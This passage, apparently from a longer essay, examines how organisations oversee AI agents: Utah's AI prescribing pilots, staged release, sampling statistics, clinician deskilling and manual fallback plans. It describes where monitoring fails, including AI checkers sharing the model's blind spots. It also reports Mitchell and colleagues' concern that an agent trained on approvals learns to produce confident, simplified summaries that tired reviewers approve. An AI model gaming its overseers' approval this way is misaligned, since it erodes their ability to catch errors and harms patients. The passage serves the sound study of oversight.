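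The comparison with dictation is weak in one respect, because an ambient scribe generates the wording that a dictating doctor would choose herself. The recording may then be the only evidence of what the doctor decided. If she told a patient to stop tacrolimus but signed a note reading "Continue tacrolimus", a recording could show what she told the patient. Without it, the note would count against her. Deleting recordings also prevents a hospital from measuring how often its scribe makes errors, as Guo and colleagues' study, which had no recordings, illustrates.

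One case doesn't settle the legal position. McDermott's *All about AI scribes* explains that under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, patients can ask for copies of records used to make decisions about them, and that a recording or transcript may count, depending on how the provider uses it. This could discourage careful checking, because if doctors regularly consult the transcript, their hospital may find it harder to argue that it isn't part of the record. Discovery, in which one side in a lawsuit demands documents from the other, is separate from this right of access. Reed Smith's *AI is changing the definition of a record* says of organisations in general that courts increasingly treat prompts, AI responses and logs as open to discovery.

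Those who want labels and evidence of review in the record worry that a later reader won't know whether anyone checked the text. Lawyers who advise hospitals worry that extra material will bury the clinical reasoning and give opponents more to search. James Flynn, a lawyer at Epstein Becker Green, would ask whether an AI output materially informed or documented a clinical decision. Prompts and confidence scores may be worth keeping for an audit, in his view, but not beside the note. His colleague Alaap Shah proposes separating three kinds of material:

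| Material | Where Shah would keep it | What an investigator could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Content a clinician has reviewed | Clinical record | What the clinician accepted |
| Drafts and advisory content | Under a retention policy | What the clinician changed |
| System logs and confidence scores | Technical files | Which software ran, and when |

The last column is an inference from what each kind of material contains. The split is sensible and would give both sides much of what they want. A nurse could read a short, clean note, and an investigator could still find the draft if the files shared an identifier, as the events in a good audit trail do. The note would need only a brief label marking it as AI-drafted.

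But a retention policy can require deletion on signing, so the split doesn't settle the main dispute. Keeping every recording forever would be hard to justify, since patients tell doctors things they wouldn't want stored. It would be reasonable to keep the transcript at least until the patient has had time to read the note, act on it and complain, and to limit access to people checking the note or investigating an error.

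The technical files could also hold evidence of review, such as how long the note was open and which source links the doctor clicked. A 600-word note takes about two and a half minutes to read at 240 words a minute. If a doctor signed it after four seconds, a patient's lawyer could use that to argue that the doctor didn't read it. The hospital should want to know too, especially if most of its doctors sign that fast, because it probably hasn't given them time to read.

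## Trial runs, staged release and sampling of results

A reviewer who can't follow an agent's steps may still be able to judge its results. A dermatologist, for example, can say whether a cream suits the skin in a photograph without knowing how software analysed the image. An organisation can oversee an unfamiliar process by checking its results, closely at first and more lightly as good results accumulate. The usual stages are a shadow run, approval of every case, review after the fact, and sampling.

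Utah is trying staged release with AI that prescribes medication. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office and the agency that regulates a profession can together make an agreement with a company to relax a state rule for it for a limited time. Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions, signed such an agreement in October 2025. Nolla Health's AI began a pilot for new acne prescriptions on 5 October 2026.

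### The shadow run

In a shadow run, a new system works on live cases, and staff record its outputs without acting on them. Trading firms do something similar when they test algorithms away from live markets.

Suppose the general practice in the invented example handles 400 repeat-prescription requests a day. For 20 working days, staff process every request as before, and the agent proposes its own answer but cannot issue anything. This gives the practice 8,000 pairs of answers. If the answers differ in 240 pairs, two pharmacists can judge those pairs without knowing which answer came from the agent. They should also judge a few hundred matching pairs chosen at random, because staff and the agent can make the same mistake.

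During a shadow run, the old process can make the agent look more capable than it is. If the receptionist rings a patient and types the new dose into the record before the agent reads it, the agent gets the answer from her, and after the redesign she won't be making that call. The practice can avoid this by giving the agent the record as it stood when the request arrived.

A shadow run also can't show how people will behave once the agent's answers are used. Patients may learn which replies get them their tablets fastest, and pharmacists may check less carefully. But it is the safest stage at which to find failures, because they don't harm patients.

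Both Utah companies cited comparisons made before launch. Doctronic's proposal to the state cites 500 urgent-care consultations in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. Urgent care differs from renewing long-term medicines, so this is weak evidence for the pilot. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, mentions more than 10,000 cases tested in advance. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) also reports the company's claim that clinicians agreed with over 96% of its recommendations in real cases. Nolla's AI chooses from a short list of approved treatments, which may make agreement fairly easy.

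### Approving every case

The next stage puts a person between the agent's answer and its effect. Published accounts of how Nolla does this differ:

| Stage | ASCO AI in Oncology on Nolla | Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy on pilots of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every case | A physician approves each prescription for 100 patients | Two independent physicians approve each prescription |
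| Review after the fact | Daily, for 500 patients | Weekly, once doctors and AI agree in at least 95% of cases and the AI has missed no hard stops |
| Sampling | Weekly, on a sample of unstated size | Monthly, on at least 10% of prescriptions |

A hard stop is a rule that makes the software refuse a patient or refer them to a doctor, for example because the patient is pregnant, is under 18 or has severe acne. The state expects the 95% agreement to hold over "hundreds of cases", which 100 patients could supply only if many of them received several prescriptions. The binding terms are in the safety protocol attached to Nolla's contract. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires Nolla to follow that protocol for 12 months and allows changes only if all parties sign them.

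Having doctors approve the AI's answers shows how it handles real users, who send blurred photographs and forget to mention things, and catches some errors before they do harm. It is a poorer measure of accuracy, because a doctor who sees the AI's answer first may accept it even if she would have chosen something else, and her attention may lapse after a long run of good answers. The agreement rate would measure accuracy better if each doctor chose a treatment before seeing the AI's.

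### Reviewing after the fact

In the third stage, the AI acts on its own and a doctor reviews every case afterward. At this point the company can follow what happens to patients after the AI's decisions. Nolla's patients check in weekly, and Fadul says those who don't improve move to a clinician.

This stage is safe only if errors cause harm slowly. If the AI chose the wrong cream for one patient a day, a daily review would usually catch the error after that patient had used the cream briefly, while a weekly review might find seven patients with irritated skin. That may be tolerable for acne, but a similar delay would be much less so for apixaban and rivaroxaban, two blood thinners that Doctronic is allowed to renew, because a patient on the wrong dose could bleed before anyone reviewed the prescription.

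The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases for checking the AI's prescription renewals. Physicians would check renewals for the first 250 patients before the prescriptions reached a pharmacy, and renewals for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. They would then check 5–10% of renewals each month. The agreement specifies the figures Doctronic must report, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no thresholds for passing.

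The list had more than 170 drugs, so 250 patients would average fewer than two per drug. Blood thinners could have advanced to the second phase on the strength of easy renewals of hay-fever tablets. The state has since changed the rule so that each group of medicines advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and only with the office's approval. This is a clear improvement, although most of the evidence for a group will still come from its most commonly prescribed drugs.

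The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports no serious safety incidents in roughly the first three months of the pilot. Doctronic rated the cases in which its AI and the doctors disagreed, and placed none above "minor-to-moderate risk". The pilot was still in its first phase, in which a doctor approved every request, so these results can't show how the AI performs alone. The office also said it had no robust evidence of benefit yet.

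### What a run of clean cases proves

Suppose a reviewer finds no errors in *n* cases. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 100 clean cases, the error rate could therefore still be as high as 3%. The bound falls to 1.2% after 250 cases and 0.6% after 500. (The formula given earlier for approval gates has a slightly higher bound because it uses a two-sided interval.)

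These figures assume that every case has the same chance of error and that one error doesn't make another more likely. Five prescriptions for one patient don't meet the second condition, so they are closer to one case than to five. The figures also assume that future patients resemble past ones. A pilot that begins with young adults who have mild acne provides little evidence about older patients with several illnesses.

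The calculation also holds only if reviewers recognise every error. If they recognise only a share *d*, the bound becomes 3 ÷ (*n* × *d*). In Dissanayake and colleagues' coding experiment, people fixed 39% of planted defects. If *d* is 40%, the bound is 7.5% after 100 apparently clean cases and 1.5% after 500. Doctors checking acne creams may catch a far larger share, but a company can find out only by planting known errors in their queue.

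Utah's 95% standard allows five disagreements in 100 cases, which is compatible with a true disagreement rate of about 10%. Many disagreements would be matters of taste, such as which of two suitable creams to try first, but an agreement rate counts these the same as a dangerous choice. Counting missed hard stops separately helps distinguish the dangerous choices.

But how informative "no missed hard stops" is depends on how many patients should have triggered one. If two of the first 100 applicants were pregnant and the software stopped both, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 78% on its miss rate for pregnancy. (The 3 ÷ *n* shortcut doesn't work for numbers this small.) Submitting 300 invented applications from pregnant patients would be much more informative. If the software stopped them all, the upper bound would be 1%.

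### How much a sample can catch

Once a company reviews only a sample, it will miss most rare errors. If one prescription in 1,000 is wrong, the chance that a random sample of 50 contains an error is:

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%

If a company issues 1,000 prescriptions a week, about one of them wrong, and its reviewers check a sample of 50, they have about a 2% chance of catching an error that week if they recognise 40% of the errors they see. Even perfect reviewers would need 14 weeks to have an even chance of seeing a single error, and by then about 14 wrong prescriptions would have gone out.

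A small sample is much better at detecting a breakdown. If an update raised the error rate to 10%, a sample of 50 would contain at least one error 99.5% of the time.

Choosing riskier cases can improve the odds for rare errors. Take the same 1,000 prescriptions and suppose the software marks 100 of them as high-risk, perhaps because the patient takes other medicines or sent a poor photograph. The reviewers pick 40 of those and ten of the rest. The result depends on how good the marking is:

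| Where the errors are | Chance that the 50 cases include an error |
|---|---|
| Half in the high-risk group | 19% |
| Spread evenly, so the marking is useless | 4.9% |
| All outside the high-risk group | 1.1% |

In the last row, risk-weighted sampling does worse than random sampling. The ten ordinary cases are worth keeping because checking them is the only way to discover that the marking is wrong.

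The error rate from a risk-weighted sample also needs correcting before anyone quotes it. If reviewers find two errors in the 40 high-risk cases and none in the ten ordinary ones, the raw rate is 4%. But high-risk cases make up only a tenth of all prescriptions, so the estimated rate for all prescriptions is 5% × 0.1 + 0% × 0.9 = 0.5%. That estimate is very rough because the sample includes only ten ordinary cases.

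### When to go back a stage

Utah requires companies to report a severe adverse event, a critical system failure or a data breach within 24 hours. The report halts the AI's independent decisions, and doctors go back to reviewing everything. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also says a pilot can't advance if it misses a benchmark.

Ordinary errors need a threshold, because a system with an acceptable error rate will still produce a few. Suppose a company tolerates a 1% error rate and reviews 100 prescriptions a month. It could decide to go back a stage if it finds four or more errors. This rule would send the system back in about 2% of months if its true error rate were 1%, and in about 74% if the rate had risen to 5%. A lower threshold would catch the rise sooner but cause more false alarms. The company should set the threshold before it sees the results, or managers will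 be tempted to explain away the error that reaches it.

The table sets out a possible scheme. Only the first row follows Utah's rule.

| What happened | What the organisation does |
|---|---|
| A severe harm | Returns to approval of every case |
| Four or more ordinary errors in the monthly 100 | Reviews every case after the fact |
| A new model version | Repeats the shadow run, then a period of full review |
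| A new drug or type of patient | Approves every case in that group only |
| Reviewers miss many planted errors | Improves the reviewing and recounts the clean cases |

### What results can miss

Some harms appear only after a pilot has ended. A Utah agreement initially lasts 12 months at most, but a patient whose tablets no longer control her blood pressure may feel fine for years before she has a stroke. Acne was a good choice for a pilot this short, because a patient can usually tell within a few months whether a cream works. For blood pressure, a company would have to measure something that changes earlier, such as the share of patients with a recent reading in the target range.

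Severe harms may also be too rare to appear in the cases reviewed. Doctronic's first two phases, as originally planned, covered 1,250 patients. If one renewal in 10,000 causes a serious injury, a reviewer who checks 1,250 renewals has about a 12% chance of seeing at least one. It would take about 30,000 renewals without a serious injury to bring the 95% upper bound on the injury rate down to one in 10,000. A company can look for such failures before they occur by paying people to attack the system. An outside team attacked Doctronic's system and found potential weaknesses. The office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely, which is reassuring about honest patients but less so about people who lie to get a drug.

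A model update can make all earlier evidence out of date. After 500 cases without an error, the upper bound on the error rate is 0.6%, but only for the version tested. The Doctronic agreement promises regular updates to the AI's guidelines and safety settings, but does not say that an update restarts the count of reviewed patients.

Starting from zero after every small change would be expensive. A company can instead run the new version on the 500 saved cases and have doctors judge only the answers that changed. If 490 stay the same, they have ten to read. This works well when the input is a photograph and a form, but less well for an agent that interviews patients, because the new version may ask different questions and nobody knows how the old patients would have replied. It also won't reveal faults in kinds of cases missing from the saved set, so the company still needs a fresh shadow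 run.

An AI checker is less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the model it checks. Doctronic's agreement provides for a second language model to review every patient interaction, which would be impractical for any team of doctors. Suppose the first model gets 20 of 1,000 prescriptions wrong and the checker normally catches 90% of errors, so two should get through. If ten of the 20 come from a phrase that both models misread, the checker passes all ten of those and one of the others, so 11 get through, but the dashboard would look fine in both cases.

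Using a different company's model as the checker may help, though two models trained on similar text could still miss the same errors. Like a human reviewer, the checker should at least read the hospital's original letter, not the first model's summary. People also have to review some cases that the checker passed, because if they see only the flagged ones, they won't see the errors that both models miss.

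The choice of measures can also hide a loss, as counting only drug errors would have done in Pittsburgh. For its later phases, Doctronic must report patient satisfaction and how fast a renewal reaches the pharmacy, but results on both may be good even when a patient gets the wrong tablets.

Doctronic's AI does some of what the old process did by accident. It asks every patient about side effects and about all their medicines and supplements, so a patient could well mention the supermarket ibuprofen. It also asks whether they have had the blood tests their drugs require, but a patient may not know that a test is overdue. A company could measure how often tests are missed by following a group of patients for three months, counting how many had the tests they needed, and comparing them with similar patients whose doctors renewed their prescriptions.

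### Results or steps

Utah's officials argue for judging results. They say legislators wrote most of the state's rules before this technology existed, so a rule can block a useful product for reasons unrelated to the harm it was meant to prevent. A supervised pilot produces evidence about whether to change the rule. The office's director, Zach Boyd, also points to a shortage of health workers, long waits and high prices. Running out of tablets because no doctor was free is also a bad result for a patient, but rules that only prescribe steps don't take it into account.

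Doctronic's proposal adds that the doctor's step is often cursory, since clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. The company has a commercial interest in saying so, but Grant and Guthrie's observations of British duty doctors, who signed prescriptions for patients they often didn't know, lend the claim some support. If a doctor spends only ten seconds on a renewal, requiring that step does more to ensure a doctor signs the prescription than to ensure a doctor considers it.

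In an April letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote that every refill requires a fresh clinical assessment to adjust the dose, look for side effects and new interactions, and make sure that the drug still works. Without one, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Division of Professional Licensing and Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) notes that 11 of the board's 14 members signed the letter. Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI* reports that they wanted the pilot "immediately suspended". Doctronic replied that physicians were overseeing every prescription in the first phase.

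The board's argument is strongest where results are slow or rare, because those running the pilot would then discover a mistake only after it had harmed patients. The argument is weaker as a description of ordinary practice, because the board describes what a doctor ought to do at each refill, and the pilot should be compared with what doctors actually do.

A draft law that Utah published on 24 November 2026 adopts part of each side's position. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), the draft defines "meaningful review" as a licensed provider's evaluation of one patient's output before it reaches that patient, with the power to change or reject it. Review doesn't count if it covers only a sample, happens afterwards, or is done by someone with too many cases or too little time. The draft would still allow systems without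 such review under temporary supervised agreements like Nolla's and Doctronic's. Sampling would remain a way to monitor a company's system, but the company could no longer describe it as a doctor's review of the patient's case.

That distinction seems right, so how far to rely on results should depend on the drug. With an acne cream, bad choices show up quickly, are common enough to count and are usually easy to reverse. With a blood thinner or a long-term heart drug, some of the old steps are worth keeping even if no sample so far has shown a problem.

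A workflow can keep a step even if a doctor no longer does it. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to require that Doctronic's AI have access to a patient's health record, and weighed the benefits against the information doctors usually have when they renew a prescription. With that access, the state could require the software to find a recent kidney test before renewing certain blood-pressure drugs. A reviewer could check any sample of renewals for this step without understanding anything else the agent did.

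## Keeping people able to understand the process and take over

If sampling shows that an AI agent is getting cases wrong, someone may have to do its work by hand until engineers fix it. But the people who knew how may have left, or may not have done the job for months. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the same problem in industrial plants and aircraft.

### Why automation makes taking over harder

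Bainbridge argued that designers automate whatever they can and leave operators to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Operators keep the skills for both jobs only by running the process themselves.

An experienced operator can move a plant to a new output level with few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. After a year of only watching, an experienced operator may be a novice again, yet has to take over just when the plant is behaving oddly and needs more skill than usual. Operators also need to know what the plant is doing when they take over. On manually controlled plants, they would come in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for it, but an emergency may not leave them that long.

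Watching a screen doesn't keep people ready to take over. Even highly motivated people can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour if little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

The argument doesn't apply equally to every process. If a process can stop cheaply and safely, software can shut it down and nobody needs to take over in a hurry. If it fails within seconds, no person could respond in time, so Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response, or no plant at all if the consequences of failure would be unacceptable. If alarms are frequent, operators get regular practice. The problem is worst for a system that rarely fails, can't simply stop, and gives people minutes or hours to act. Many clinical and office workflows fit that description.

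The first automated plants relied on operators who had previously run them by hand, but their successors would not have that experience. An organisation that introduces agents now is in the same position, so success in the first year is weak evidence of success in the tenth. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a reassessment three decades later, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

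### Doctors working without AI after using it

The most discussed measurement of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. In late 2021, four Polish centres installed AI that marks possible growths on the screen. It turned on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it.

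*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age, sex and symptoms.

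But the centres also became busier. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggested that doctors may have been rushed or tired. The researchers had no record of how long each inspection took, which would have helped to test this. Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. A changed habit is no better for patients than a lost skill, but it may be quicker to reverse.

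*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) objects that two other measures did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with real skill loss. This objection is only partly convincing, because one of the measures, adenomas found per examination, did fall by a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, and the study may have been too small for that drop to reach statistical significance. The other, advanced adenomas, stayed level at about 0.06 per examination.

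It is harder to explain why the detection rate with the AI switched on was 25.3%, still below the 28.4% doctors had achieved before they had any AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided work has already deteriorated. It is also possible that the later patients had fewer adenomas and the adjustment did not account for this.

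A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. It counted examinations that found a growth of at least 5 mm, so its rates aren't comparable with the Polish ones.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
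|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate differed significantly between the first and last periods. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93 (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), so a modest loss is still possible. The less experienced doctors started the trial nearly two years before the last period, on average, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss.

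Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegians had stopped. If so, the effect should fade in a hospital that permanently returns to manual work. But an outage is more like the Polish arrangement, since doctors who normally have the software are suddenly without it.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review from October 2026, found direct evidence of clinical skill loss only in the Polish study, whose researchers have said they designed it to generate hypotheses. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes a stronger test. Teams would receive an AI checking tool in random order, and researchers would periodically take it away and measure how well people worked without it. Comparing teams that had used the tool for different lengths of time would help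 separate lost skill from changes in workload or in the cases.

### Coding and office work

For coding, the better evidence is about learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which professional software engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those who had AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz and didn't finish significantly faster. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that there were 52 participants and that those who delegated the work to the AI scored lowest. But participants chose how to use the AI, so those who were struggling may have delegated more.

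In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 29 students with AI averaged 89% on a coding assessment, and 26 without it averaged 69%. Right afterwards, 48% of the AI group could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 85% of the others. A programmer who remembers none of the code will take longer to repair it when the agent is unavailable, though recalling a line isn't the same as understanding a program.

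AI doesn't always reduce learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* also reports a trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, in which access to an assistant raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations. The gains were concentrated among people who asked it to explain concepts. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants, AI lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mainly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. An organisation may therefore be able to protect juniors' learning by changing how they use the agent instead of taking it away.

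Much less is known about whether experienced office workers lose skills they already have. *Brainrot* (2026) cites a trial in which almost 1,000 management consultants did data-science tasks better with AI, but the result doesn't show how well they would do their usual work without it. *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (2026) warns that professionals may not notice their own decline and often play it down, so asking them isn't enough. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) suggests giving workers some tasks to do without AI and tracking the results over time, which would be practical for most offices.

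### Whether overseeing agents wears down the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument to people who review agents, and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". A reviewer who mostly approves finished work looks for evidence and weighs alternatives less often, and so gets worse at both. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which developers train an agent on users' approvals, tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, and the agent learns to produce confident, simplified summaries that are even easier to approve.

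Theirs is a position paper, and it doesn't test the remedies it recommends. The evidence for them varies:

| Remedy | How it would work | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | Reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's | Yes, with AI advice: it can reduce over-reliance, but users may dislike it |
| Planted errors | Reviewers who miss them get a break, a different task or retraining | As a way to measure reviewing, but not as a way to improve it |
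| Rotation | People alternate between AI-assisted and unassisted work | Mitchell and colleagues cite a 1996 study of older automation |
| Unaided practice | People regularly do the underlying task alone | No trial with AI yet; *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* suggests one |
| Monitoring reviewers' questions | A manager checks whether people seek more evidence when stakes rise | No, this is a new proposal |

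Unaided practice is the most direct answer to Bainbridge's problem, and she recommended it, either as a short period of hands-on control in each shift or on a simulator. But according to *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, an aviation regulator encouraged pilots to practise without measuring the practice.

Planting errors in an agent's work to keep reviewers alert can make them stop trusting the agent. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate for this reason. An organisation can reduce the risk by telling reviewers that it plants errors, revealing each one soon afterwards, and leaving them out of the agent's published error rate. It must also ensure that a planted error can't take effect if the reviewer misses it.

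Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to judge performance. A reviewer who knows that fast approvals look bad can simply leave the page open longer.

One of the three objections the paper answers is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a document to evaluate, whereas an agent's user has to authorise actions in a plan that is already running. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. These arguments explain why adapting may be hard, but they aren't evidence that people fail to adapt, and the Norwegian colonoscopy results suggest that some effects may fade.

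Others argue that better explanations and interfaces will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that explanations can be wrong and that no interface makes up for a reviewer who is worn out or doesn't know the subject. A test by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues supports this view, since people caught no more wrong answers with a redesigned trace.

Even if agents become better aligned, people will still need to be able to take over. An agent that never makes a mistake can still go offline, and someone then has to do its work. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that nobody has yet demonstrated the advances needed to make human oversight unnecessary.

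### Which steps people must be able to follow

Keeping every step readable would give up much of the benefit of a redesign. Bainbridge noted that a person can monitor a computer's decisions in detail only if the computer uses methods, and works at a speed, that the person can follow, even when these are not the most efficient. An organisation therefore has to choose which steps are worth keeping readable despite the lost efficiency.

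Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue that when people stop watching each step, checking moves into permissions, records, validation and repair, and often falls to users too late for them to prevent the harm. They would put checkpoints before actions that are consequential and hard to reverse, where uncertainty is high, and where an action affects people other than the one who delegated it.

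Public descriptions of agent systems rarely explain how people can intervene. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 papers and other documents. Of these, 37 clearly described records of what the agent did, but only six made clear where the checkpoints were, two described how to recover from a wrong action, and one described how an affected person could challenge it. The sample isn't representative because they chose documents with plenty of technical detail. A system may also have controls that its public documents don't mention.

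Wu and colleagues use a similar test, but they also ask whether a qualified person can inspect the output and recognise a failure. If not, putting a person at that step achieves little. In their example of an AI that interviews people for a survey, the agent may reword questions and sort the answers, but researchers decide what the survey is for and what the results mean. They also do the first round of coding themselves, partly so that the AI's version doesn't influence them and partly so that junior staff learn to judge answers.

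People don't have to be present at every chosen step all the time. Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, describes "intervening use", in which people occasionally interrupt an automated process to temporarily take control or adjust a setting. In one of his cases, a German car factory used software to predict machine breakdowns, and a plant operator decided whether each warning needed action. So many warnings were false that operators began to save them up and deal with the urgent ones first. An intervention point needs to come up often enough to keep people in practice, but not so often that they start to ignore it.

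### Choosing the steps in an insurance claim

Suppose an insurer receives 200 home water damage claims a day, and an agent handles them from the first photograph to the payment. Everything in this example is invented. At each step that the insurer keeps readable, the agent stops and shows a person the policy clause, the original evidence and its proposed decision. The person reads them before anything leaves the company.

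| Step | Reason to keep it readable | When a person reads it | Claims a day | Minutes each | Hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gather documents | None: easy to repeat | Not routinely | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Decide whether the policy covers the damage | Can be uncertain | Unclear wording or evidence | 30 | 10 | 5 |
| Estimate the repair cost | Can be uncertain | Poor photographs | 20 | 12 | 4 |
| Refuse a claim | The customer may give up and live with the damage | Every refusal | 16 | 15 | 4 |
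| Pay a claim | Money is hard to get back | Payments above £2,000 | 40 | 3 | 2 |
| Blame a neighbour for the leak | Affects someone outside the contract | Every time | 6 | 20 | 2 |

This comes to 17 hours a day, which needs about three people if each can review for six hours. Checking cover, cost and payment on all 200 claims would take 83 hours and need 14 people.

Checks delay claims as well as taking up staff time. A payment check takes three minutes, but a claim that arrives in the evening may wait until morning for it. That delay is tolerable for a new carpet but not for an emergency plumber, so the insurer could let the agent book a plumber immediately, up to a fixed price, and could decide later who pays.

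Staff could also intervene occasionally, as Herrmann describes. For example, when a hard frost bursts hundreds of pipes and the claims look unusual, a manager might lower the £2,000 threshold to £500 for two days.

The three reviewers would see mostly disputed and expensive claims and could lose their sense of what an ordinary one looks like. Each could handle two ordinary claims a week from start to finish before seeing the agent's answer. At 45 minutes a claim, this would add four and a half hours of work a week across the team. Handling these claims gives the reviewers practice and lets the insurer check whether they can still do the work.

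### Going back to paper in a hospital

Hospitals have to plan for treating patients when their electronic health record (EHR) software is down. On a hypothetical ward, the plan has to preserve three things.

When the software fails, the ward needs current data. Suppose the software saves a copy of every patient's medicines and allergies to a separate, battery-powered computer each hour. It saves one at 2:00, a nurse gives a painkiller at 2:20, and the system fails at 2:50. The copy lists that dose as still due, so another nurse could give it again. Staff therefore have to write down every dose they have given since 2:00 before they give any more.

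They also need paper forms that every department accepts. A paper drug chart is no use if the pharmacy fills only electronic orders, as the Rotterdam pharmacy did after its hospital adopted computerized order entry.

Lastly, the hospital needs enough staff who can work without the software. A pharmacist might screen 30 orders an hour with the software but only ten when she has to look up drug interactions herself. If the wards send 20 orders an hour, the queue grows by ten an hour and reaches 60 after six hours. The hospital needs a second pharmacist on call, or a rule about which orders go first.

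A drill can test all this while the real system stays on, so that no patient depends on the result:

1. The hospital picks a ward and a time without warning, sometimes at night.
2. Staff who aren't needed for patients get the last saved copy, the paper forms and several invented cases. One patient arrived after the copy was made, one needs an urgent antibiotic, and one received a dose just before the failure.
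3. An observer times each order until the drug would reach the patient, and counts missed doses, repeated doses and overlooked allergies.
4. Staff type the paper records into a test copy of the EHR, and the observer looks for anything lost on the way.
5. The hospital fixes what went wrong and repeats the drill with different cases.

Changing the cases matters because written procedures can't cover every failure. Bainbridge pointed out the irony of training operators to follow instructions and then relying on them to provide intelligence. She recommended practising general problem-solving strategies, because people can't simulate faults they haven't foreseen.

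A failure caused by an agent may be harder to handle than an outage. If an agent has been writing wrong doses since Monday, Thursday's saved copy contains them too, and staff who switch to paper will keep giving them. After using the kill switch, the hospital needs the audit trail to find every dose the agent changed, and someone has to check those doses before the ward relies on the copy.

### When the old capacity is gone

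Being able to understand a process isn't the same as being able to run it. The insurer's three reviewers can follow any claim, but if the agent fails and they handle claims by hand, they can complete only 24 of the day's 200:

claims a day = 3 people × 6 hours × 60 minutes ÷ 45 minutes per claim = 24

The backlog would grow by 176 claims a day and reach 880 after five working days. That may be acceptable if only 20 customers a day have lost their heating or water, because the reviewers can help them first and let the others wait. If 40 customers a day need urgent help, the insurer has no adequate fallback, however skilled its reviewers are.

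The capacity to take over can also disappear outside the organisation. Ford's suppliers stopped sending invoices, so its accounts department could not have gone back to matching them, even with all its former clerks. If a general practice replaces its local pharmacy with an automated dispensary, the pharmacy may have closed by the time the practice needs it again.

An organisation in this position can rehire staff or pay another firm to be on standby. It could run a second automated system, though one built on the same model may fail at the same time. It can also look for a safe way to pause. In the repeat-prescription example, the practice might be able to issue a week's supply at each patient's last confirmed dose, so that staff wouldn't have to review every case that day. This would work for most blood-pressure tablets, but not if a patient's dose has just become dangerous.

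If none of these is possible, the organisation should follow Bainbridge's advice for fast-failing plants and not build the process unless it can accept the consequences of a failure. It should decide this before the redesign, when it can still keep some of the old staff. A manager can check whether a fallback still exists by asking when the team last completed a full day's urgent cases by hand, and how many of those people still work there.

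## Who answers when a rebuilt process does harm

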